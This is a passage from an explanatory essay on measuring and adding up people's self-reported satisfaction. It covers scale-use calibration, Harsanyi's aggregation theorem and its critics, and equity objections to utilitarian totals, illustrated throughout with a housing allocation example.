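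Economists who follow people over several years often compare each person only with their own earlier answers. This removes any fixed tendency to mark high or low, but not changes in that tendency. People's memories offer one clue to such changes. In some surveys, as the Happier Lives Institute points out, what people say about their past satisfaction and about how much they have improved doesn't fit the ratings they gave at the time. For this reason, Kaiser has suggested adding questions about remembered satisfaction to trials of new policies.

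Uneven spacing can mislead even when everybody shares the same scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the unmeasurable*, found in experiments that people depart only mildly from even spacing. They then recalculated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Mild departures rarely changed whether a factor appeared to raise or lower wellbeing, but they made the relative size of effects unreliable. Comparing the totals of A and B depends on relative size, because it means weighing a gain from 3 to 6 against losses from 8 to 7. If a point in the lower part of the scale is worth over a third more than a point in the upper part, B has the higher total. On this evidence, an evaluator can be fairly confident that the move helps the vulnerable tenants and hurts the others, but much less confident about whether it raises the total.

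### Calibration questions

One approach is to measure how each person uses the scale and correct for it. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) does this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some show a picture, such as a grey circle, and ask how dark it is from 0 to 100. Others are vignettes, short descriptions of a person's life that respondents rate for satisfaction. If two people rate the same circle 50 and 65, the researchers attribute the difference to how each person uses the scale.

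They describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The shifter records whether the person marks high or low overall, and the stretcher records how much of the scale the person uses. In simplified form, a rating r and the satisfaction s on a common scale are related by

r = shift + stretch × s

Suppose the housing office asks tenants to rate descriptions of a poor flat and a good one. The eight other tenants rate them 2 and 8, and the two vulnerable tenants rate them 4 and 8. The vulnerable tenants use four points where the others use six, so their stretch is 4/6 = 2/3. Their shift is 4 − (2/3 × 2), or about 2.7. On the others' scale, their 6 for allocation B becomes a 5, and their 3 for A becomes 0.5. The gap widens from −1 to −2 for B and from −5 to −7.5 for A. B now overtakes A in total satisfaction, 66 to 65. Correcting for a stretch of 2/3 multiplies the vulnerable tenants'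 gains by 1.5, the same multiplier that reversed the ranking earlier.

The survey asked 3,358 people on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, 18 calibration questions alongside questions about their own wellbeing. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give high numbers to their own lives, and people who used more of the scale on one set of questions tended to use more of it on the other. About three-fifths of the differences in scale use came from general habits that carried over from one subject to another. Some respondents answered again after a median gap of seven weeks, and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher and about half of the variation in the shifter had persisted.

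Correcting for general differences in how people use the scale matters more for some results than for others. It barely altered the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and age, but it changed several of the links for anxiety. The researchers traced this to where the answers lie on the scale. Demographic groups gave similar average answers to calibration questions that averaged about 70 out of 100, but diverged on those that averaged about 55. The variance of wellbeing across the sample fell by more than half once the researchers allowed for both scale use and random errors in answering, so an evaluator who reads the spread of raw ratings as inequality in satisfaction may be overstating it considerably.

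Newer data suggest larger effects on gaps. In March 2026 Benjamin presented results from about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. According to the Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), correcting the ratings with vignettes about life satisfaction increased the drop in satisfaction associated with unemployment from 5.8 to 7.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It also increased the coefficient on income by more than 60%. Raw ratings in this sample understated the disadvantage of both unemployed and poorer people. Ori Heffetz, also on the team, said that in their leading example the correction changed the money value of having a job by a factor of five.

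Some independent evidence supports the method. The team asked people to rate their height and weight on a subjective scale and to report them in ordinary units. After correction, the correlation between the two answers rose from 0.49 to 0.60 for height and from 0.23 to 0.51 for weight.

In *Comments on* the paper (2026), Kaiser lists the method's assumptions. One person's use of the scale must be a shifted and stretched version of another's. People must see the calibration items alike, and must rate them in the same way as they rate their own lives. Errors in the answers must be independent of one another. The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Almost everyone sees the same grey circle, but people may not rate its darkness in the way they rate their lives. Rating a vignette is more like rating one's own life, but a poor reader may imagine money troubles that a rich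 reader doesn't. Benjamin replied that imagining such details doesn't invalidate the method unless readers ignore the vignette altogether.

Two researchers reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1*, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, called the paper extraordinary. In a longer version of the reviews, Prati adds that the evidence comes from many calibration questions, while a large survey might have room for only two or three. At the workshop, Kaiser said that two vignettes are the minimum. With so few, a correction for any one person is noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other group statistics instead. The housing office could use the method for a survey of thousands of tenants, but not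 to adjust the ratings of Maria and one other person.

Kaiser's main reservation is that almost all of the evidence comes from people going about their ordinary lives, and nobody yet knows whether help from a policy, such as a cash grant or a new home, changes how recipients use the scale. If it does, the evaluator needs calibration questions before and after the grant or move.

### Rescaling each person's range

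A simpler method needs no extra questions. The evaluator rescales each person's ratings so that their worst option scores 0, their best scores 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion. Theorists call adding up these scores relative utilitarianism. Rescaling removes differences in how people use the scale, but it assumes that going from the worst option to the best matters equally to everyone.

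B is worth three points more than A to each vulnerable tenant, and A is worth one point more than B to each of the others. If A and B are the only options, rescaling makes each of these differences count as 1. A then wins by 8 to 2, because a neighbour's one-point loss weighs as much as a vulnerable tenant's three-point gain.

The method also lets options that nobody would choose affect the result. If we add allocation C, in which the others rate their homes 4, their scores for A, B and C become 1, 0.75 and 0, while the vulnerable tenants' scores are 0, 1 and 0. A and B then tie at 8. If the others rated C at 1 instead, their score for B would rise to 6/7 and B would win by about 8.9 to 8. If they rated C at 5, their score for B would fall to 2/3 and A would win by 8 to about 7.3. The winner depends on C even though the ratings of A and B stay the same. Hall and colleagues show the same flaw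 with a small example and warn that a designer could exploit it by adding a bad option to the list. An evaluator who uses this method should fix the list of options, or a best and worst case, before seeing any ratings.

A related technique, standardising, subtracts a person's average rating over several questions and divides by how much that person's ratings vary. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this confuses how people use the scale with how they feel. A tenant who gives her flat, her street and her landlord low ratings may rate harshly, or may have a bad flat, a dangerous street and a negligent landlord. Subtracting her average removes both her harshness and her misfortune from the data. Standardising would therefore be a poor way to prepare data for measuring the gap between groups, which is meant to detect such misfortune.

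### A common unit

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing the units on two people's utility scales would require some "outside thing" that both people could measure, and that such a thing seemed to be missing. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose a way to supply it using only people's rankings of outcomes.

In the familiar starting case, each tenant's satisfaction equals the value they place on the home plus the number of pounds they have left each week after rent. An extra £1 adds exactly one to every tenant's satisfaction, even if they value the home differently. The pound is therefore a shared unit, and there is no need to compare how much it matters to different tenants.

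Caradonna and Raines generalise this to any operation that adds a quantity t of something to an allocation. They write φₜ(x) for allocation x with t units added. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding t units and then s more must be the same as adding t + s. The operation is a common unit if, for every person,

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

The operation needn't hand out a physical good; it could, for instance, raise everyone's income by the same percentage. It is useful because the definition refers to what happens in the world and not to anyone's feelings. They prove that a planner who uses only the comparisons this unit justifies, and accepts Arrow's other conditions, has to add up people's satisfaction.

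However, more than one unit may fit the way people rank outcomes. Suppose two tenants who care only about their own money have £100 and £400 a week left after rent, and the office can give £20 to the poorer one or £50 to the richer one. If the unit is a pound, the £50 grant adds more satisfaction. If the unit is a proportional rise in the money left after rent, the £20 grant adds more, because it is a 20% rise for the poorer tenant and £50 is a 12.5% rise for the richer one. Both units agree with how each tenant ranks outcomes. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units needs further economic or ethical reasons, so Robbins's ethical assumption returns here.

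When people have consistent preferences about risky prospects, three methods all add up satisfaction, but in different units: rescaling everyone's satisfaction to the same range, multiplying gains over a benchmark, and summing utilities as Harsanyi proposed. If those preferences are varied enough, every total with a common unit is one of these three or a simple combination of them. An evaluator who switches methods therefore changes how much each person's gain counts, even if they describe the switch as a technical adjustment.

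Under this theory, people with equal utilities do not necessarily feel equally satisfied. Some sets of preferences may share no unit, and then the theory gives no total. Where a common unit exists, it fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so changes in utility can be compared between people but levels cannot. The housing office could use the unit to calculate how much a move from A to B raises the signed gap, but it would still need evidence such as calibration questions or the condition of the two flats to say that Maria is worse off than her neighbour.

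## The case for adding satisfaction up

A shared unit makes it possible to add people's satisfaction, but doesn't justify doing so. An evaluator could use the same comparable numbers to rank outcomes by the satisfaction of the worst-off person, as maximin does, or by the sum of the numbers' square roots. Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular, and little more in Mill's. Harsanyi supplied the main arguments for summing in the 1950s.

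### Counting everyone equally

The older case for adding up satisfaction starts from equality. Mill credited Bentham with the maxim that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wrote that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

Many rules count people equally, if that means only that swapping their places makes no difference. Maximin, for example, gives allocation B a score of 6 whichever tenant has the 6. Adding satisfaction up also requires that a one-point gain matter the same no matter who gets it or how well off they already are.

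Together with the Pareto test, this second idea implies ranking allocations by total satisfaction. Taking a point from a tenant at 8 and giving it to a tenant at 3 must leave the allocation as good as before. By repeating such transfers, using fractions of a point where necessary, the housing office can turn A into an allocation where everyone has 7, and B into one where everyone has 6.8. Everyone prefers 7 to 6.8, so A is better.

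But the second idea is almost the same as the conclusion, so anyone who thinks it matters more to raise Maria from 3 to 4 than to raise her neighbour Tom from 8 to 9 will reject it. Harsanyi tried to make a stronger argument by starting from premises about risk.

### Not knowing who you will be

In 1953 Harsanyi described an impartial observer who chooses between allocations without knowing which person they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. The observer ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. When the observer imagines being Maria, they take on her tastes too, and so rank flats as she would. Harsanyi thought that the observer's preferences coincide with impartial moral judgement.

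Suppose the observer's utility in each tenant's place equals that tenant's rating. Allocation A offers a 20% chance of a 3 and an 80% chance of an 8, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7. B's is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.8. These are the average ratings, so the observer ranks the allocations in the same order as their totals. Rawls used a similar device but gave his choosers no probabilities, and argued that they would choose a rule close to maximin.

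An observer could be more cautious about ending up in a bad flat. If this observer's utility is the logarithm of the rating, a rise from 3 to 6 is worth as much as a rise from 4 to 8. Expected utility is then about 1.88 for A and 1.92 for B, so the observer prefers B. The chances are still equal and the observer still maximises expected utility, so impartiality and rationality alone are not a reason to use the total of the ratings.

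### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, needs no imaginary observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider his work on adding a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. The aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility.
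- Society also ranks risky prospects by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. In a stronger version, society also prefers a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Philosophers call the third premise ex ante Pareto because it applies before anyone knows how a gamble will turn out. The first two premises amount to four conditions. Any two prospects must be comparable. The comparisons must be transitive, so that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. The third condition, independence, requires that adding the same chance of another prospect to both of the prospects being compared does not change which is better. The fourth is that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

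Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using the example of two people dividing fruit. The same steps work for Maria and Tom, who are each about to move into a new flat.

1. Set the scales. For each of them, the worst possible flat has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Maria's utility for her new flat is the number a that makes her indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a probability a of the best flat and otherwise the worst. Suppose a is 0.6, and that the same question gives Tom s = 0.7. On society's scale, both having the worst flat scores 0 and both having the best scores 1. The unknown is x, society's utility when both have their new flats.

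2. Change one person's flat at a time. Keep Tom in the worst flat. Maria is indifferent between her new flat and her gamble, and Tom's situation is the same either way, so society is indifferent too. Call society's utility w when Maria has the best flat and Tom the worst. The gamble is then worth a × w to society, and so is Maria's new flat. By the same reasoning, Tom's new flat with Maria in the worst one is worth s × v, where v is society's utility when Tom has the best flat and Maria the worst.

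3. Toss a coin. In one prospect, heads gives both tenants their new flats and tails gives both the worst. In another, heads gives Maria her new flat and Tom the worst, and tails does the reverse. Under either prospect each tenant has an even chance of the new flat, so both are indifferent, and society must be as well.

4. Compare the two prospects. The first is worth ½x and the second ½aw + ½sv. Therefore

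x = aw + sv

With w and v both at 0.5, x is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. Society's utility is a weighted sum of Maria's and Tom's. Expected utility is a sum over one person's possible outcomes, and the coin toss in step 3 extends that sum to the actual outcomes of several people.

The proof uses outcomes that the office might never be able to produce, such as both tenants living in the single worst flat. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this because an ethical theory can cover merely possible cases. Other proofs avoid such outcomes, but their algebra is harder and their weights may not be unique.

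The theorem allows w and v to differ. Its stronger Pareto premise requires positive weights, but the weaker one allows zero or negative weights. If the tenants' ratings were utilities of this kind, giving the vulnerable tenants a weight above the earlier threshold of 4/3 would put B ahead of A. A person who prefers A and a person who prefers B could then both accept every premise.

Equal weights need another principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This assumes that levels are comparable. If Maria at level p and Tom at level q is as good as the reverse, then

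u_Maria(p) + u_Tom(q) = u_Maria(q) + u_Tom(p)

With p fixed, Tom's utility at any level therefore equals Maria's at that level plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compare allocations, so we can use the same utility scale for both.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

Even if the office has solved the problem of weights, the utilities summed in the theorem are still von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers derived from a person's choices between gambles. In the 1970s Sen objected that these numbers need not measure how well people fare.

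Allocations B and D have the same total satisfaction because the two vulnerable tenants have ratings of 6 and 6 in B and 2 and 10 in D. Suppose each tenant would accept a flat rated about 5.2 for certain in place of a coin toss between a 2 and a 10. A utility equal to the square root of the rating fits this choice. The vulnerable tenants' utilities then add up to about 4.90 in B and 4.58 in D, so B is better. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but adding these utilities gives extra weight to people with low ratings, which adding ratings does not.

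John Weymark, who developed the objection in 1991, also pointed out that the choice of utility numbers is partly a matter of convenience. Expected utility theory starts from a person's ranking of prospects, and many sets of numbers represent the same ranking. If we replace each utility u by eᵘ, we get the same social ranking of allocations by multiplying the new numbers as we did by adding the old ones. So the addition in Harsanyi's formula may reflect the choice of numbers more than any ethical principle.

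One response is to add a premise that the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Utility is then a linear function of well-being, and the theorem does support adding well-being. But the hypothesis implies that a certain well-being of 5 is no better for you than an even chance of 0 or 10, and many people would disagree. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. With equal treatment, Harsanyi's premises require the same attitude to risk in well-being for everyone, and risk neutrality is the symmetrical choice. This is a weak reason, since everyone could as easily share a mild aversion to risk.

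Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by arguing that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a box "twice as big" as another has twice the side length, face area or volume. In the same way, people agreed that some lives were better than others without having a definite measure of how much better. Harsanyi could therefore define differences in well-being by people's attitudes to gambles without departing from what the word already meant. Greaves thinks Sen and Weymark were asking him to match a quantity that nobody had specified.

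Other ways of measuring satisfaction also rest on assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in a mild condition it would take to outweigh one person in a severe one, which presupposes that benefits to different people can be added. They also ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that each further year is worth as much as the last. Hedonists have proposed counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, but there may be many such steps between two states that we would ordinarily call nearly the same. A person's choices between gambles at least show how much a change matters to them.

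Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent measure. They imagine a classical utilitarian who has satisfaction scores unrelated to risk and ranks riskless outcomes by adding them. They assume this person can extend the ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Moving one point of satisfaction from Tom to Maria leaves the classical sum unchanged, so it must also leave the sum of their gamble-based utilities unchanged, whatever levels they start from. That is possible only if each point of satisfaction is always worth the same amount of gamble-based utility. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the classical scores.

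Fleurbaey and Mongin's added assumption is stronger than it looks. Consider a coin toss that gives Maria a satisfaction of 2 and Tom 10, or the reverse. A classical utilitarian judges either result as good as 6 for each, and so must judge the toss as good as 6 for each. But if Maria and Tom are each indifferent between the toss and a sure 5.2, Harsanyi's conditions require society to judge the toss only as good as 5.2 for each. The classical utilitarian can therefore meet those conditions only if people are neutral about risks to their own satisfaction, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian theorist who would reject the assumption, but a utilitarian who thinks it reasonable to avoid such risks would have to reject it.

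Greaves criticises their method from the opposite direction. She thinks that if there is no definite quantity of well-being apart from gambles, the extra scores have no interpretation beyond the mathematics. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out. He still finds no compelling ethical reason to treat the resulting numbers as the right measure of differences in well-being.

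If the office measures satisfaction by asking tenants about gambles, Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding the results once the office has settled the weights. Ratings from 0 to 10 don't come from gambles, so Greaves's argument doesn't apply to them. The office could ask tenants whether they would swap a flat rated 6 for a coin toss between flats rated 2 and 10. If most refuse, Harsanyi's argument supports choosing B over D, but the total of the ratings doesn't reflect that difference.

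### Fair chances and unequal results

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about society's ranking in 1967. Suppose Maria and Tom have equal claims to one flat, and whoever gets it has a satisfaction of 1 while the other has 0. The office can give the flat to Tom or toss a coin for it.

| Decision | Maria's expected satisfaction | Tom's expected satisfaction | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
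| Give the flat to Tom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ | 1 |

If it is equally good for Tom or Maria to have the flat, expected utility theory implies that the toss is no better than giving it to Tom. Diamond thought the toss better because it gives Maria a fair chance. He was willing to accept the independence axiom for a person's own choices but not for society's.

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper subtitled "Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?" He argued that people should meet higher standards of rationality when they decide on behalf of others than they do in their private affairs. He also suggested that birth was already a lottery for people's positions in life, so a second one would add nothing.

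The first argument works only if a preference for fair chances is irrational, which is the point in dispute. The second seems to excuse too much. If the office gave Tom the flat because he was the manager's cousin, Maria would hardly accept that she had had her chance before birth. A utilitarian can still favour a draw for its effects, such as preventing favouritism and reducing resentment. Broome suggests counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Losing a fair draw and never having a chance are then different outcomes for Maria, so preferring the draw no longer conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. But an evaluator who collects only ratings of flats will not record this harm.

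A different objection concerns the coin toss in step 3 of the proof. In the first prospect, Maria and Tom either both get their new flats or both get the worst. In the second, one of them always does better. Harsanyi's premises make the two prospects equally good, because each tenant has the same chances in both. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake will prefer the first. If Maria stands for the vulnerable group and Tom for everyone else, and their new flats are equally good, then however the coin lands, the gap is zero in the first prospect but not in the second. The theorem is therefore also an argument against giving the gap any weight of its own.

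Critics such as Adler, Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve keep the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. They point out that everyone accepts the gamble only because nobody knows yet who will lose. But they might have to prefer a sure satisfaction of 5 for each of two tenants to a coin toss that gives one tenant 2 and the other 10, even when both tenants want the toss.

Agreement in advance can also rest on mistakes. Maria and Tom may both support a scheme because each believes they have an 80% chance of getting the only good flat. According to Greaves, Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that individuals are the final authority on their own tastes but not on matters of fact.

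### Undecided people and people who care about others

Two papers from 2026 change Harsanyi's other assumptions about people. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop the requirement that everyone can compare every pair of prospects. In their model, each person has a set of utility functions and judges one prospect at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

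Suppose Maria can't decide how much it matters to live near her sister, and her flat in allocation B is worth 6 on one view and 9 on another. With equal weights, B's total is 68 on the first view and 71 on the second, while A's is 70. In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed that the usual Pareto condition still leads to weighted sums, but lets society ignore some of the combinations of people's utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, society must not think so either. They prove that, for every combination, society must then keep a utility function that is a weighted sum of the functions in that combination. This gives the housing office a reason to publish both totals and not to claim that either allocation is better.

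*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) deals with people who care about one another's satisfaction. Applying Harsanyi's theorem would mean adding their overall utilities, which gives popular people the extra weight that Dworkin objected to. The paper instead requires independence of outside concerns. With three or more people, only one rule meets this requirement while also treating people equally and respecting unanimous preferences. It adds each person's satisfaction with their own situation, using an exchange rate between any two people that is the geometric mean of everyone's rates. If three tenants think a point for Maria is worth one, two and four points for Tom respectively, society's rate is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2.

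This rule can violate the Pareto condition, because society may rank one option above another even when everyone considers the second at least as good. An evaluator who ignores popularity in this way therefore can't fully rely on Harsanyi's third premise.

### Adding without risk

Harsanyi had a third argument, based on a 1952 theorem by the economist Marcus Fleming. It assumes that if two outcomes differ only for two people, which one is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. This assumption is called separability. With at least three people, we can take a small improvement for Maria and look for an improvement for Tom that is morally worth the same. By repeating this, we can divide everyone's situation into steps of equal moral value, and the outcome with more steps in total is better.

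This gives a sum of steps, but a step need not equal one point of satisfaction. Raising a tenant from 3 to 4 might be worth three steps, and raising one from 8 to 9 only one. Anyone who rewards a narrower gap must also reject separability, because whether a gain for Maria narrows or widens the gap depends on how well the other tenants are doing.

In 1977 d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers found conditions that lead to the plain total. The evaluator may have to deal with any list of satisfaction scores, and the ranking must satisfy the following:

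- Pareto: an allocation that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher, and two allocations rank level if everyone is equally satisfied with both.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two allocations depends only on people's satisfaction with those two.
- Equal treatment: swapping the scores between people makes no difference.
- Unit comparability only: as before, a common positive multiplier or a personal constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

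Allocations B and D show how the proof works. The first vulnerable tenant has 6 in B and 2 in D, the second has 6 in B and 10 in D, and each of the others has 7 in both. By the last condition, we can subtract 2 from all the first tenant's scores, 6 from all the second's and 7 from everyone else's. B becomes 4, 0 and eight more zeros, and D becomes 0, 4 and eight more zeros. These lists differ only in who has the 4, so B and D are equally good by equal treatment. Repeating such steps shows that any two lists with the same total are equally good. A is therefore as good as everyone having 7, and B is as good as everyone having 6.8, so A is better than B by the Pareto condition.

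Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, found a close link between this proof and Harsanyi's. Once the ranking depends only on satisfaction scores, requiring society to obey independence under risk is equivalent to the condition about units. Mixing two prospects equally with a third halves everyone's scores and adds an amount for each person that is the same for both prospects. Under the condition about units, such a change can't affect the ranking. So an evaluator can't accept expected utility for society and also let levels of satisfaction affect the ranking. Mongin also found that most of the result holds without equal treatment. The other conditions lead to a weighted sum, but some weights may be zero, and one person could have all the weight.

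Some critics reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss David Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under one option, four healthy children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we know only which option each child prefers, the first wins four to one. Comparing these options with others, such as one in which a healthy child dies, shows how little the extra toy matters.

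Peitler and Schlag relax the condition and derive relative utilitarianism, the rescaling method under which the choice between A and B could depend on C. The objection applies to rankings and is much weaker against d'Aspremont and Gevers, because if units are comparable, the satisfaction scores for the two options already show that the fifth child's loss is enormous.

The condition about units is harder to defend. It requires one person's point to be comparable with another's, and it also requires the ranking to ignore all comparisons of level. The proof subtracted 2 from one tenant's scores and 6 from the other's, which removed the fact that D leaves someone at 2. An evaluator with no information about levels may have to accept that loss, but one with evidence from calibration questions or the state of the flats has no obvious reason to ignore that evidence.

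A defender of the total can allow comparisons of people's satisfaction levels and rely on other conditions. In 1978 Eric Maskin derived the total from equal treatment, separability, Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity. Continuity means that tiny changes in satisfaction can't cause jumps in the ranking. He also required the ranking to stay the same when everyone's scores are multiplied by the same positive number or when the same constant is added to them all.

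A rule that adds square roots fails this last test. It ranks scores of 1 and 9 equal to two scores of 4, because the square roots add up to 4 in both cases. If we add 10 to every score, the square roots of 11 and 19 add up to about 7.68, while those of two 14s add up to about 7.48, so the unequal pair ranks higher. Someone who wants to give extra weight to the worse off by adding square roots must say where zero satisfaction lies and show that this point is more than a convenient start for the scale.

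## What a total leaves out

Harsanyi, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived a sum from general conditions. Critics of the total usually start from particular cases in which the option with the most satisfaction seems wrong. How much their objections matter depends on the decision. Only a few apply if the housing office moves from allocation A to allocation B, because people gain or lose a few points, all ten keep a home, and the office can change its mind next year. Almost all of them apply to a hospital with one ventilator and two patients, because the hospital can't undo its choice and the patients may differ in age, disability and life expectancy.

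### Who gets the satisfaction

Suppose the office changes allocation A so that Maria's rating of her flat falls from 3 to 2 and Tom's rating of his rises from 8 to 9. The total is still 70, but the gap widens from −5 to about −5.6.

Most economists who study inequality would call this a change for the worse. Their usual test is the Pigou-Dalton principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it for income, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality if the poorer person gains exactly what the richer one loses and the two don't change places. Applied to satisfaction, the principle favours a transfer from Tom to Maria. A utilitarian is indifferent to that transfer because the total stays the same. Rules that favour the worse-off, such as adding the square roots of people's satisfaction, rank it as an improvement.

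*The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives a larger example. In one society, 1,000 people each have a well-being of 45. In another, 500 people each have 80 and 500 each have 20. The unequal society has the higher total, 50,000 against 45,000, so a utilitarian must prefer it, though many people wouldn't.

A total leaves out how satisfaction is distributed. This objection affects more ordinary policy decisions than any other objection to the total, because almost every tax, benefit or housing reform shifts satisfaction between people at different levels.

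### Diminishing returns

Utilitarians have long replied that governments hand out money and homes, not satisfaction, and that an extra unit of most goods adds less satisfaction the more of them a person already has. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, compares what $500 would do for Jeff Bezos, a professor and a Bangladeshi factory worker. Bezos would probably not notice it. The professor might book a better hotel for her next conference. The factory worker's income for the year would roughly double, and the money might pay for a child's schooling or a new roof.

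Venkatesh cites studies in which reported well-being rises with income, but by less and less as income grows, and others that find the same for health. Relative wealth also seems to matter, since people who have less than those around them tend to report lower satisfaction and have worse health, even when they can easily meet their basic needs. Both findings give utilitarians reasons to reduce differences in wealth.

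An equal split gives the highest total satisfaction in the special case where the amount to share is fixed and everyone has the same satisfaction curve, with each extra unit adding less than the last. Suppose two people share 10 units of money, and each gets a satisfaction of √x from x units. An equal split gives a total of 2√5, or about 4.47, while a split of 8 and 2 gives about 4.24. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since equality is a by-product of the assumption that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same amount.

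When the amount to share isn't fixed, incentives also matter. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, who defends utilitarianism, argues in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (1993) that if everyone took home the same income after tax, people would have less reason to produce what others want. Total satisfaction is therefore highest at some point short of full equality.

Venkatesh also doubts that egalitarians want equal satisfaction. A wealthy, powerful man might have migraines so bad that his life goes worse than that of the woman who cleans his office. If equal satisfaction were the aim, there would be some reason to cut her wages and let him keep the money. Most people find that unattractive, and an evaluator who defined the vulnerable group by low satisfaction alone would have put him in it. But the example depends on the remedy, since her wages would do little for his migraines. If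 the choice were between a migraine drug for him and a small bonus for her, many people would give him the drug, partly because he is so much worse off.

Venkatesh accepts that utilitarians don't care how people share a fixed total of well-being. Diminishing returns therefore explain why the office should give the next pound to Maria, but they don't explain what is wrong with moving a point of satisfaction from her to Tom.

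### People who gain less from the same help

The reply from diminishing returns fails when people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same money. Suppose Tom gets √x from x units, and a disabled tenant gets only half as much, or ½√y from y units. The office has 10 units to divide. The total is highest when one more unit would add the same amount to either person's satisfaction:

1/(2√x) = 1/(4√y)

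This gives √x = 2√y, and so x = 4y. Tom gets 8 units and the disabled tenant gets 2.

| Units for Tom and for the disabled tenant | Tom's satisfaction | Disabled tenant's satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 3.54 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 3.35 |
| 2 and 8 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

Sen, who devised this kind of case, describes the disabled person as "doubly worse off" because she gets less satisfaction from any given income and the utilitarian then gives her less income. Equal satisfaction requires exactly the reverse split, which lowers total satisfaction to a fifth below its maximum.

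Sen doesn't claim that this happens to everyone with a disability. A person who is worse off at every income may still gain more from the next pound. Suppose the tenant has to spend her first 2 units on a wheelchair and after that gets as much from money as Tom does, so her satisfaction from y units is √(y − 2). The total is then highest when she gets 6 units and Tom gets 4, giving each a satisfaction of 2. In this case, maximising the total fully compensates her for the cost of the wheelchair. But it fails people who benefit less from extra help, such as someone with severe pain that treatment only partly relieves. Sen adds that his objection doesn't require the worse-off person's needs always to come first. It only requires giving some weight to her low level of satisfaction in itself, which maximising the total doesn't do.

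Health services meet the same problem when they add up QALYs. Suppose an operation would give each of two patients ten more years of life. One is otherwise in perfect health, and the other uses a wheelchair and has a state of health rated 0.8 in surveys. The operation is worth 10 QALYs for the first patient and 8 for the second, so an evaluator who ranks patients by QALYs would give the wheelchair user lower priority. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay for Morbidity and Mortality Risk Reductions* summarises the debate that followed in the early 2000s. Some researchers proposed to value the operation as if it restored both patients to perfect health. But a treatment that cured the disability would then be worth nothing, because the calculation already counts the patient as perfectly healthy. Researchers call this the QALY trap. It arises because one number measures both how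 well off people are and how much it is worth to save them.

An evaluator who ranks patients or projects by satisfaction gained per pound should check whether people with disabilities or chronic illnesses end up at the bottom. In housing, this check matters most for adaptations such as ramps and lifts, which can cost a lot per point of satisfaction gained.

### Do people mistake satisfaction for money?

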